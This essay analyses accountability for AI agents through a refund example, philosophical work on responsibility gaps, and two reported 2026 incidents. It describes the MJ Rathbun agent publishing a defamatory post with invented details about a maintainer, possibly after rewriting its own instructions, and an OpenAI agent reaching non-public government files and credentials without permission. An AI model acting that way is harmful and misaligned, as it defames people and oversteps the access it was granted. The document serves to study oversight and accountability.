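# Autonomy, auditability and accountability in AI systems: why a capable system may leave no one who can be held to answer

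## Three separate properties: autonomy, auditability and accountability

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending messages, running code or making payments. When an agent does something it should not have done, people want to know what happened, whether it broke a rule, and which person or organisation has to answer for it. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have studied these questions under three headings. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving each step. A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for someone to establish later what it did and whether it followed the rules. Accountability means that an identified person or organisation must explain an action and can face consequences for it. A system can have one of these properties without the others, so a capable agent can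 still leave nobody to answer for what it does wrong.

### A refund that should not have gone out

Suppose an online marketplace uses an agent to handle complaints. The agent can read the order database, write emails and pay refunds from sellers' accounts. A human supervisor must approve any refund over $200. The agent refunds $900 to a buyer whose return period ended months ago. The seller wants to know who acted, on whose authority, whether the payment broke a rule, and who answers for it.

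It is true that the refund agent made the payment, but the seller also needs to know who was behind the agent. One company, the developer, built the underlying model. Another, the deployer, turned the model into a customer-service product. The marketplace is the operator, because its employee wrote the instructions and switched the agent on. Attribution means linking the payment to the system that made it and to the people or organisations behind that system. Attribution can also become outdated. If the deployer has since moved to a newer model and the employee has rewritten the instructions, the agent's name is still on the payment, but the system that made the payment no longer exists. Attribution is stable if it survives changes like these.

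Engineers use the term "delegation chain" for the sequence of people, agents and tools through which permission for an action passed. Here the marketplace authorised the employee, the employee gave the agent access to the payment tool, and the agent may have handed the eligibility check to a second agent. An opinion essay in Undark (2026) calls for an "answerability chain", a path from the agent's action back to the person who authorised it. The essay asks who authorised the scope of the action, who could have prevented it, and who must take responsibility afterwards. These may well be different people. The payment tool's records will show that the agent had permission to pay, but that doesn't establish that anyone wanted this payment.

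Whether the payment broke the $200 rule depends on what the log contains. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, point out that checking a rule against a record has three possible results: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record cannot settle the matter. Say the log holds the time, the amount and the recipient of every payment but has no field for a supervisor's approval. Then nobody can work out from the log whether the $900 refund had approval, and logging another million payments in the same format would not help. (A usable approval field is only part of what an audit needs; the framework in *Auditable Agents* has five conditions.)

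The facts about what happened do not settle who must answer for it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four meanings of "responsible": causing an event, having a role with duties attached, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. Causing an event does not by itself make someone liable for it. The employee who switched the agent on is one cause of the lost $900, and so is the buyer who asked for the money. Porter and colleagues also take the standard view that an AI system can be a cause but cannot bear legal or moral responsibility, so whoever answers to the seller has to be a person or an organisation.

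The definition of accountability that best fits this case comes from the public administration scholar Bovens, who complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the word had become a dustbin for good intentions. Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them every time, but they must be possible. Otherwise the actor is only providing information. For the same reason, Bovens considers transparency insufficient. If the marketplace published every log, the seller could read them all, but no one would be obliged to answer the seller's questions.

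Nian and colleagues use "accountable" more narrowly, for a system whose compliance with policy an auditor can determine and whose violations the auditor can assign responsibility for. This makes their central claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, nearly true by definition, but the claim is much less obvious under Bovens's meaning. Some legal systems impose strict liability for certain harms, a duty to pay that does not depend on proof of fault. A court applying such a rule could make the marketplace repay the seller without anyone learning why the agent paid.

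None of the seller's questions concerns the agent's capability, meaning how hard a task it can complete. Capability is separate from all three properties, though it is easy to confuse with autonomy. A very capable model that drafts refunds for a clerk to check and send has little autonomy. A ten-line script that pays out whenever a courier marks a parcel as lost has a lot of autonomy but hardly any capability. Autonomy in this sense also doesn't make a system a moral agent. An article on AIhub warns that confusing functional independence with moral agency gives people a way to deflect responsibility, so the seller should expect to be told that "the agent did it".

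### Four claims that need different evidence

People who say that AI agents create an accountability problem may be making any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Autonomy, auditability and accountability are distinct properties.
2. Capability does not imply auditability.
3. More autonomy tends to reduce accountability.
4. Beyond some level of autonomy, full accountability is impossible.

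The properties are distinct because one can change without changing another. Adding an approval field to the refund log makes the agent more auditable without making it less autonomous. Requiring a supervisor to click to approve every refund makes the agent less autonomous, but it doesn't make the agent more auditable if the log still doesn't record the clicks.

A capable system is not necessarily auditable, and one clear counterexample is enough to establish this. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) provides a whole class of them. Agents built on language models now fix faults in software projects and operate websites over many steps. When researchers replayed existing agent logs through a monitor designed to check rules about sequences of events, they found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The monitor needs such fields to check a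 rule that depends on history, like "a supervisor must approve before the money leaves". Without them, it could do little more than flag types of action that are risky in general. The claim is modest, since all of these agents could become auditable if somebody added the missing fields.

A tendency for autonomy to reduce accountability is harder to establish, because a single case can neither prove nor refute it. Testing for it would require comparing many systems at different levels of autonomy while holding the logging, the industry and the law roughly constant. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* gives a reason to expect the tendency but doesn't measure it. One more automated action costs almost nothing, while answering for a disputed action takes a person's attention, evidence and the authority to put things right. If the marketplace's agent handles a hundred times as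 many complaints next year, the number of supervisors probably won't grow a hundredfold. The essay proposes measuring "accountability elasticity", which is how much an institution's capacity to explain, intervene and correct grows as its operations grow.

The essay's example doesn't fit a simple version of its claim well. The insurer Cigna reportedly had a claim-review system called PXDX that let company physicians deny claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A physician signed off on every denial, so on paper the system had very little autonomy, but the physicians didn't have time to look at the claims. Either the harm comes from the volume of decisions and has little to do with autonomy, or a formal approval step is a poor measure of how autonomous a system is. Anyone testing for a trend will have to find out what the approvers actually do.

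Showing that full accountability is impossible above the threshold requires a proof, because no number of failures can show that success could never happen. A single fully accountable system above the threshold would refute the claim. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) offers a proof for a formal model of humans and AI agents acting together. How far the proof applies to real systems depends on how well the model's assumptions fit them.

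### Good records and nobody to answer

A system can also be easy to audit when no one is accountable for it. The ten-line script that pays out on lost parcels can log each payment, the condition that triggered it and the version of the code, so an auditor could replay its entire history in an afternoon. But the programmer who wrote the script has left, the team no longer exists, and the finance department thinks IT is responsible for it.

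Something similar happened on a much larger scale with the first Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) describes the sequence. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a subroutine crashed when it tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format too small to hold it. The standby copy of the software crashed first, and the active copy, which was running the same computation, crashed almost immediately afterwards. The subroutine had no purpose after lift-off, but the engineers had left it running in case of a short launch delay. The crash sent bad data to the guidance software, which swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered, the airflow tore off the boosters, and the self-destruct mechanism fired as designed. The direct losses were about $370 million.

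The failure involved no learning system, and an inquiry board could trace it to one number conversion. Even so, nobody held any individual or any part of the development team directly responsible. Responsibility fell partly on the programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers. Many of these groups could have exposed the fault before the launch, but none did, because each looked only at its own part of the project. According to Kroll, the European Space Agency was certainly responsible as an organisation, and the accident changed how its engineers worked, but the agency could also have named leaders beforehand who would answer for the whole project.

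The same situation can arise in a modern office without any malfunction. *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility* (Heilbrunn, 2026) describes a company that turns down a job applicant with the help of an AI system. A data scientist designed the model, personnel staff chose the variables, an outside firm supplied the infrastructure, recruiters read the recommendations, managers approved the decision and compliance officers checked the procedure. The company's archive holds the data, the model versions and the time of each human intervention. Yet no participant can account for the whole decision, though each can explain part of it.

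Heilbrunn goes further and argues that as organisations get better at tracing decisions, people who can answer for them become harder to find. The recruitment case is an illustration and can't support that claim. It shows that full tracing and missing responsibility can occur together, but not how often they do or whether one causes the other. Heilbrunn's standard is also demanding, because only a human who understood and judged the decision could be accountable for it. Bovens allows an organisation to be the accountable actor. An employment tribunal could question the company, find against it and order it to pay, even if everyone who worked on the decision kept blaming someone else.

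### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Ariane 5 and the rejected applicant are both examples of what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is very hard to identify anyone responsible for it. Dennis Thompson wrote about the problem among public officials in 1980. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three were treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting software companies own a product while disclaiming liability for it. All four are about people and institutions, and a society could lower any of them without changing how computers work.

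In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines create a different kind of problem. The argument assumes that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. This condition fits ordinary machines well, because the manufacturer transfers control to the operator by explaining in the manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no one using a candle would expect it to explode.

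A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that an expensive meeting goes ahead without him. The building's operator gave no command that caused the delay. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had altered its own parameters to suit the traffic in the building. Matthias generalises from cases like this one in five steps:

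- As programming moves from hand-written code to neural networks and then to programs that evolve, programmers lose control over the product and can no longer check it for errors.
- The machine's surroundings increasingly shape its behaviour, in place of a fixed initial program.
- To adapt, the machine has to learn while in use, and so it will make mistakes while in use.
- Human supervision is often impossible, either because the machine has better information or works too fast, or because a supervisor for each machine would cost too much.
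- Society won't give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them, and that blaming someone anyway would be unjust. This is the responsibility gap, in which a machine has done harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for responsibility.

The inference is only as strong as the assumption that someone who could not predict an action was not in control of it in the sense that matters. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He also accepts that some accidents have never had a culprit. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely driven Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is to blame, and society spreads the cost through taxes or insurance.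 A critic can fairly ask why an accident involving a learning lift should worry anyone more than the loss of that vehicle.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) defines a responsibility gap as a case where it would be unfair to blame anyone for what a system did, and where the system's autonomy is the reason. Suppose an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle she can neither control nor predict, without trying to reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, even though she couldn't predict the particular accident, because she was wrong to send the vehicle out without precautions. The same goes for anyone who acts recklessly or means to cause harm. Königs argues that people who believe in responsibility gaps must therefore either hold that autonomy excuses even careless and malicious people, which is hard to believe, or accept that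 it doesn't and explain which cases still count as gaps.

Even if some responsibility gaps remain, Königs asks what is so bad about them. The usual worry is that people will have no incentive to take care if no one is to blame. But careless people are still to blame, and society can still censure them, charge them for the damage and punish them. Königs adds that it may not be unjust to make even blameless people pay for harm they caused. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that it is incoherent to suggest a responsibility gap might not be bad, since calling it a gap already implies that something is missing that ought to be there. The disagreement is partly about how to define the term. Königs notes that if the definition includes that "ought", the thesis would simply become that responsibility gaps do not exist.

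A more practical difficulty with Königs's reply is that it depends on being able to tell the careless from the careful. We would need to know whether the marketplace tested its refund agent before giving it access to sellers' money, and whether anyone had noticed earlier mistakes and ignored them. If the marketplace kept no records, it may be blameworthy without anyone being able to show it. The incentive to take care would then weaken, for a reason unrelated to the philosophy of control. Königs also deliberately sets aside the problem of many hands by imagining one engineer who designs, builds and operates the vehicle alone, but hardly any commercial agent is designed, built and operated by one person.

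Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that the debate was treating several problems as one. Learning machines are only one source of gaps, in their view; bureaucracies and companies can produce them with very little AI. They distinguish four:

- A culpability gap opens when people have a legitimate excuse for a harm, as with an avoidable road crash that nobody involved could individually have predicted or prevented. This is the gap Matthias described.
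- A moral accountability gap opens when people cannot explain their own reasons to one another. Their example is a doctor who relies on an AI system and can't tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis.
- A public accountability gap opens when public bodies cannot explain their decisions to the public, for instance because the real discretion has moved to private contractors who are harder to scrutinise.
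- An active responsibility gap opens earlier, when the people who design or use a system are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or are not able or motivated to carry it out.

The wrong refund could involve most of these gaps. Perhaps no one at the marketplace could have foreseen the payment. The supervisor who takes the seller's call may be unable to explain it. Whoever connected the agent to the payment tool may never have thought to set a cap. If the operator were a tax office, there would be a public accountability gap too.

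The division matters because a remedy for one gap can leave another open. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise "fatalists", among them Matthias, who think the gap cannot be closed, and "deflationists", who deny that there is anything new to worry about. (Tibebu and Shemtaga class Königs's paper, written a year later, as deflationist.) Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are just as wary of people who expect a single technical or legal fix to be enough. Under a strict liability rule, for example, the marketplace would have to repay the seller the $900. But the seller would still not know why the agent had paid it out, and the marketplace might keep running the agent without a cap and treat the occasional repayment as a cost of doing business.

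## The MJ Rathbun agent: a personal attack by an agent with an anonymous operator

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh. He had nobody to complain to, whereas the seller in the refund example at least knows which marketplace to contact. The agent's operator said nothing for six days, then came forward anonymously.

### A rejected code change

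Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python. It has about 130 million downloads a month. Anyone can offer a change to its code by opening a "pull request" on GitHub, the website that hosts the project. A maintainer then merges the change or closes the request. Around 11 February, an account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request to replace a slow array operation in three files. Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a post on the agent's blog, reports that the replacement took 36% less time, 13.18 microseconds instead of 20.63.

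Shambaugh closed the request. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to vouch for any new contribution, because poor machine-written submissions were straining its volunteers. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up and measuring the speed-up than the fix would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the computer running the code, so they wouldn't have merged the change anyway.

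Within about two hours of the pull request, the agent published an attack of about 1,100 words on its blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh writes that the post accused him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, used personal information from around the internet, and presented invented details as fact. *Two Hours of War* lists the agent's steps. It looked up Shambaugh's past contributions with GitHub's command-line tool and found that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from him. It then published the post and linked to it in a comment under the closed request. The link was wrong, so the agent deleted the comment and posted a corrected one.

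An apology post followed within three days, but the attack stayed online and the agent's account kept offering code to other projects. In his second post, archived by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to the agent's blog rather than to his own account of events or the GitHub discussion.

The affair also produced an example of accountability working normally. The news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. When he objected, the site admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. The site's statement drew more than 1,300 comments, and Shambaugh observed in his third post on The Shamblog that the commenters knew whom to be unhappy with. The agent's falsehoods and the invented quotations both apparently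 came from language models, but only Ars Technica had a name and a reputation to protect.

### The operator's statement and the setup

In a statement on the agent's blog, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, fix them, open pull requests and schedule its own reminders to check GitHub. The agent was also supposed to blog often, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages. The operator's messages to the agent were five or ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

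The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went out. (The denial includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing.) After the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator's apology, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain in the statement why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

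The agent ran on OpenClaw, which is free software. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, works with any language model and stores all its data locally, with no central server between the user and the agent. Rathbun's operator installed it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the operator's personal files, and gave it its own accounts. The stated purpose was to stop personal data from leaking, which is sensible security practice, but the setup also kept the operator's identity separate from everything the agent used.

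The operator also switched between several models from several providers, so that no company could see everything the agent was doing. Even one provider would have been hard for an outsider to identify. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the person an agent harms can see its posts, accounts and network traffic, but not which company's model produced them. That company has detailed logs tied to a customer's account, but no efficient way to find the right session from an outsider's complaint. When the model-sharing site Hugging Face was attacked, for instance, the traffic gave the site no standard way to identify OpenAI as the vendor. OpenAI was identified only when two investigations connected.

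Even if Shambaugh had correctly guessed one of the agent's several providers, that company might have had logs of a harmless bug fix but none from the hour of the attack. No single provider could have shut the agent down for good, because the operator could have switched to another model. GitHub could have closed the agent's account, but the software would still have been running on a machine whose owner nobody knew.

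### The file the agent could rewrite

OpenClaw keeps an agent's character in a plain text file called SOUL.md, which loads every time the agent starts. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes it as one of a set of editable files. Another, HEARTBEAT.md, wakes the agent on a schedule. Both the operator and the agent can edit SOUL.md, whose default text includes the line "This file is yours to evolve". An outsider may also be able to change it through prompt injection, by planting instructions in text that the agent will read.

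The operator published Rathbun's SOUL.md in full. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech, and not "stand down" or let humans "bully or intimidate" it. It also included the instruction "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It had none of the elaborate tricks that people usually need to get past a model's safety training and make it misbehave.

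It's tempting to read the attack straight off these lines, but the file is a snapshot. Nobody outside the operator's machine knows who wrote each line or when, and the operator professed not to know when "Don't stand down" and the free-speech line had appeared or changed. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history before the operator came forward, because different histories would lead to different conclusions:

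- If the operator typed the combative lines before the attack, it was a fairly predictable result of the setup, even if the operator never intended it.
- If the agent added them, perhaps after its early visits to Moltbook (a social network for AI agents), the operator's mistake was to leave an agent unsupervised with permission to rewrite its own instructions.
- If somebody else got them in through prompt injection, that person shares the blame.

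The lines may even have been added after the attack. The operator released SOUL.md about six days later, and it contained an instruction to update the file as the agent learned. *Two Hours of War* lists lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back". If the agent copied such a lesson into SOUL.md, the file would seem to explain the attack but would partly be a result of it. There is no evidence that this happened, but a copy released the following week can't rule it out.

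Keeping a history of changes to SOUL.md would have taken little effort. The agent published its blog with git, a standard tool that records every change to a file, when it was made and which account made it. The operator could have used git for SOUL.md too, but would have had to store the record where the agent couldn't alter it and use separate accounts for human and machine edits.

Shambaugh proposed personality drift as a possible explanation, but he lacked the file history that could have confirmed it. Later research has sometimes treated the drift as a fact. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment with thirteen OpenClaw agents and cites the drift "documented" by Shambaugh as the reason none of them could write to its own SOUL.md. Blocking write access is a reasonable precaution even if the drift is unconfirmed.

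### Working backwards from the traces

Shambaugh had to rely on what the agent had left in public. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract an account's activity from GitHub, which Shambaugh used to build a fuller timeline. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours in. One person could hardly have kept this up by hand, so the pattern is good evidence that software was running the account.

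The agent's steady pace is much weaker evidence about who decided on the attack, because the operator could have sent a message in the eighth hour without changing that pace. Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but the agent was often responding to other people, so he thought the plot mostly showed when American users were awake.

The writing style, like the timeline, suggested that a human had written the operator's statement. In his fourth post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh noted that the agent's posts had the usual marks of machine-written text, such as long dashes, bold type, short lead-in questions and an unvaryingly grave tone. The operator's statement rambled and had spelling mistakes. The agent's posts also used the straight apostrophes that programmers' tools produce, while the statement used curly ones, which suggested that somebody had written it in a word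 processor and pasted it in. The agent could publish to the blog too, so the statement's appearance there did not by itself show that a human had written it.

The same clue may help show who wrote parts of SOUL.md. In the copy that Shambaugh published, the "Don't stand down" passage has curly apostrophes and the rest of the file has straight ones. Perhaps a person wrote that passage elsewhere and pasted it in, which would point towards the operator. But the agent could equally have copied it from a web page.

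Style is an even less reliable guide to who wrote the rest. Shambaugh thought that "Your a scientific programming God!" sounded human and that other lines sounded like AI. But *Is this machine playing?* (2026) includes an unrelated SOUL.md, modelled on OpenClaw's format, with almost the same advice about swearing "when it lands", including the example. Both files probably drew on a common source. So a line that sounds like a machine or a person may have been written by neither the agent nor its operator.

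### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, without the operator ordering, reviewing or approving the attack. He estimated a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target of the attack. He did not calculate them, but he published the activity data so that others could check his reasoning.

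The 5% estimate for a human impostor is the easiest to defend. In favour of an impostor, Shambaugh noted that no attack of this type had happened before, and that a Tsinghua University study estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. The 59 hours, the machine-like prose, and the speed at which long posts followed detailed research are evidence against an impostor.

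Choosing between the other two explanations is harder. Shambaugh's odds were 75 to 20, so he considered an independent agent almost four times as likely as a directed one. But the timeline, the prose and the speed do little to help decide between them, because a one-line order from the operator would have left the same traces on GitHub. The software developer Willison (2026) similarly wrote at the time that the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but that it is also trivial to prompt an agent to do such things while staying in full control.

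What remains is evidence about motive and behaviour. For an independent agent, Shambaugh cited these points:

- The operator denied directing the attack, and did eventually come forward.
- There was little reason to expect that a dispute over a minor code change would go viral.
- The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit an operator who was out to cause trouble.
- The attack stayed up after the apology, which suggests that nobody was supervising the blog.
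- Comments from the agent's account said that corrective guidance had come only after the incident.

The last of these is weak. Shambaugh had earlier advised against giving much weight to a comment to this effect, because the comment also said that the agent had deployed itself.

Shambaugh gave reasons to think the operator had directed the attack. The operator was anonymous, had waited six days, had apologised half-heartedly, and could have invented the whole statement, including SOUL.md. The operator could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours, and might have wanted attention or profit. Someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story took off on the forum Hacker News, although Shambaugh suspected opportunists unconnected to the agent.

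The evidence favours an agent acting without orders, but no one could say how strongly. The operator's message log could have settled the question if it was complete and the operator could not have altered it. The only activity logs Shambaugh had were of the account's actions on GitHub.

### Which software, whose agent, whose intention

The agent was almost certainly an OpenClaw instance, but nobody has publicly identified the model that wrote the attack. The operator may not know either, because the agent used several models in rotation. The operator could post to the agent's blog, but their name is unknown. It's possible that no human intended the attack. Better records from the model providers could help identify the model and the customer, but would not necessarily show what the operator wanted. To find that out, an investigator would need the operator's messages and the history of SOUL.md.

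Many people think the operator is responsible whether or not the operator intended the attack. Shambaugh accepted this "in theory" in his first post. The case for it is strong even on the operator's own account. The operator gave an agent the means to publish under its own name, told it to respond without asking, and didn't read what it wrote. The operator resembles the engineer in Königs's example, who sends out a vehicle she cannot predict and takes no precautions. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists the speed of the episode among the things that obscured responsibility, since everything happened too fast for people overseeing the agent to intervene. But the agent was fast because its operator had told it not to wait. Requiring it to get approval before writing about a named person would have slowed it down.

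Lawyers hold a similar view. The law firm Jones Walker summarises an argument by Gervais and Nay that a machine's autonomy doesn't end a legal inquiry into intent. Courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds, and they hold employers responsible for what their employees do. The operator remains accountable whether they ordered a smear or carelessly allowed one, though ordering it is the more serious wrong.

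An operator can take away an agent's accounts, require approval for its posts or switch it off, all without the agent's cooperation. A comment posted from the agent's account was therefore wrong to argue that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate who misbehaves, whereas an operator can do little beyond adding a note to the agent's instructions.

Calling the operator responsible had some effect even though the operator stayed unnamed. Shambaugh asked questions in public and got answers to some of them. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account then went quiet. He also asked GitHub to keep the account visible as a record. But the operator chose which questions to answer and faced no consequences under their own name. In Bovens's terms, the operator gave information to a forum that had little power over them. A court might have been able to force GitHub or a model provider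 to hand over account details, but a volunteer would have had to spend time and money to find out whether it would. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and demographic but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt.

Open-source projects have run into the same limit with their own rules. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) quotes the policy of the database project CloudNativePG, under which the human contributor is "the sole party responsible" for a contribution. A rule like this works if there is a human contributor to hold to it. After the matplotlib incident, someone pointed out on the mailing list of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, that the project's AI policy assumed there was one. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) quotes the message's conclusion that with an agent "no human will be held accountable". A project can still refuse code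 from any account without a known person behind it, but that wouldn't have stopped this agent, which published its attack on its own blog after a refusal. Shambaugh has called for ways to identify agents and trace their owners, which platforms would be obliged to enforce.

As of September 2026, the AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* entry still listed the deployer as unknown and the model as unidentified. Two months later, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) cited the case in a public request for examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation, and asked whether anyone was collecting them. Matias expects both unintended and deliberate harassment to become more common.

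## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal: a breach its developer found eight weeks later

In June 2026, an agent belonging to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, got into a data portal at Services Australia, the government agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. OpenAI had a record of the visit and could easily have said whose agent it was, but nobody at the company noticed the record for nearly eight weeks. Services Australia didn't know about the visit until OpenAI sent an email in September. Scott Shambaugh, by contrast, could read the attack on him as soon as an agent posted it, but he couldn't find out who was running that agent.

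### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a summary by Bot Mutiny, a news site that follows misbehaving agents. The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that this model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website that produces reports on Medicare use and spending on medicines.

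The agent obtained both public and non-public data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of OpenAI's account, it retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI says the agent did not access anyone's individual records. The government has said it believes this too, but no independent party has confirmed it.

OpenAI's agents reached three other government systems that month. They retrieved configuration data and logs from the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, configuration data and survey statistics from Victoria's health department, and apparently public statistics from the AIHW. By 6 October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), and Bot Mutiny has reported a notice about a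 sixth.

### Eighty-three days

The best evidence for the timeline is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled them in parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman.

Reports date the agent's access to either 18 or 19 June because of the time difference. It got in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was late morning on 18 June in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, when it was still 9 September in San Francisco. The gap is 83 days on either calendar, but Bot Mutiny counts 84 because it takes the first date from the American calendar and the second from the Australian one.

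| Date in Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability, and the agency notifies the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
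| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises in a blog post | 102 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions from a parliamentary committee | 109 |

An agent's actions can be logged without anyone reading the log, telling the affected agency or answering for what happened. In this case, a record of the run existed from 19 June, and someone had read it by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later. The affected agency learned of the access on 11 September, and nobody answered for it to a forum, in Bovens's sense, until 6 October.

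OpenAI might not have found the record even in August if its agents hadn't also broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in July. OpenAI then started looking for other victims and found the Medicare visit in a review of past runs, which Information Age quotes as covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 24 July, five weeks after the agent got into the portal, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which handles cyber security for the government, published a notice about the Hugging Face incident. As far as anyone has shown, neither the directorate nor OpenAI's security team knew then that an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government server.

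OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records, using its own models and around 7,000 dedicated processors, and it expected the work to take months. Stanford's essay on the accountability lag predicts this sort of mismatch between acting and checking. A monitor that raises an alarm while the agent is still running would cost less than a full review of old runs, because it has only one run to check.

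OpenAI then knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told Services Australia. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Earlier in September, the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles says Altman didn't mention the incident.

The email went to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked it once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Because it described a "security vulnerability", they spent the next few days testing whether the weakness was real. That was a reasonable response to a tip-off, but the email also said that an OpenAI model had already used the weakness to read internal files. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in the same email, but the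 agency took 12 days to ask for details.

The government's own *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, gives a reason for the slow progress after that. It finds that officials had well-tested procedures for malicious cyber attacks, but that these were not designed for an incident like this one. Because officials weren't sure whether the incident was new in kind, they didn't consider its wider implications early on. Even so, the government announced the incident publicly 14 days after the email, much faster than OpenAI, which had sent the email 83 days after the access.

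### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and the government agree that an OpenAI agent researching medicines reached non-public files in June without permission, and that OpenAI should have told the government sooner. Neither has found evidence that the agent saw personal information. They have left three points unclear.

OpenAI's statements appear to conflict on whether the agent obtained credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In an email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of this. Less than three weeks later, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, OpenAI's blog post listed credentials among what the agent had retrieved. OpenAI may have found more as it kept investigating, or the two texts may use the word differently. Either way, OpenAI had investigated for a month before the first notice and still had no final account, which weakens the case for having waited.

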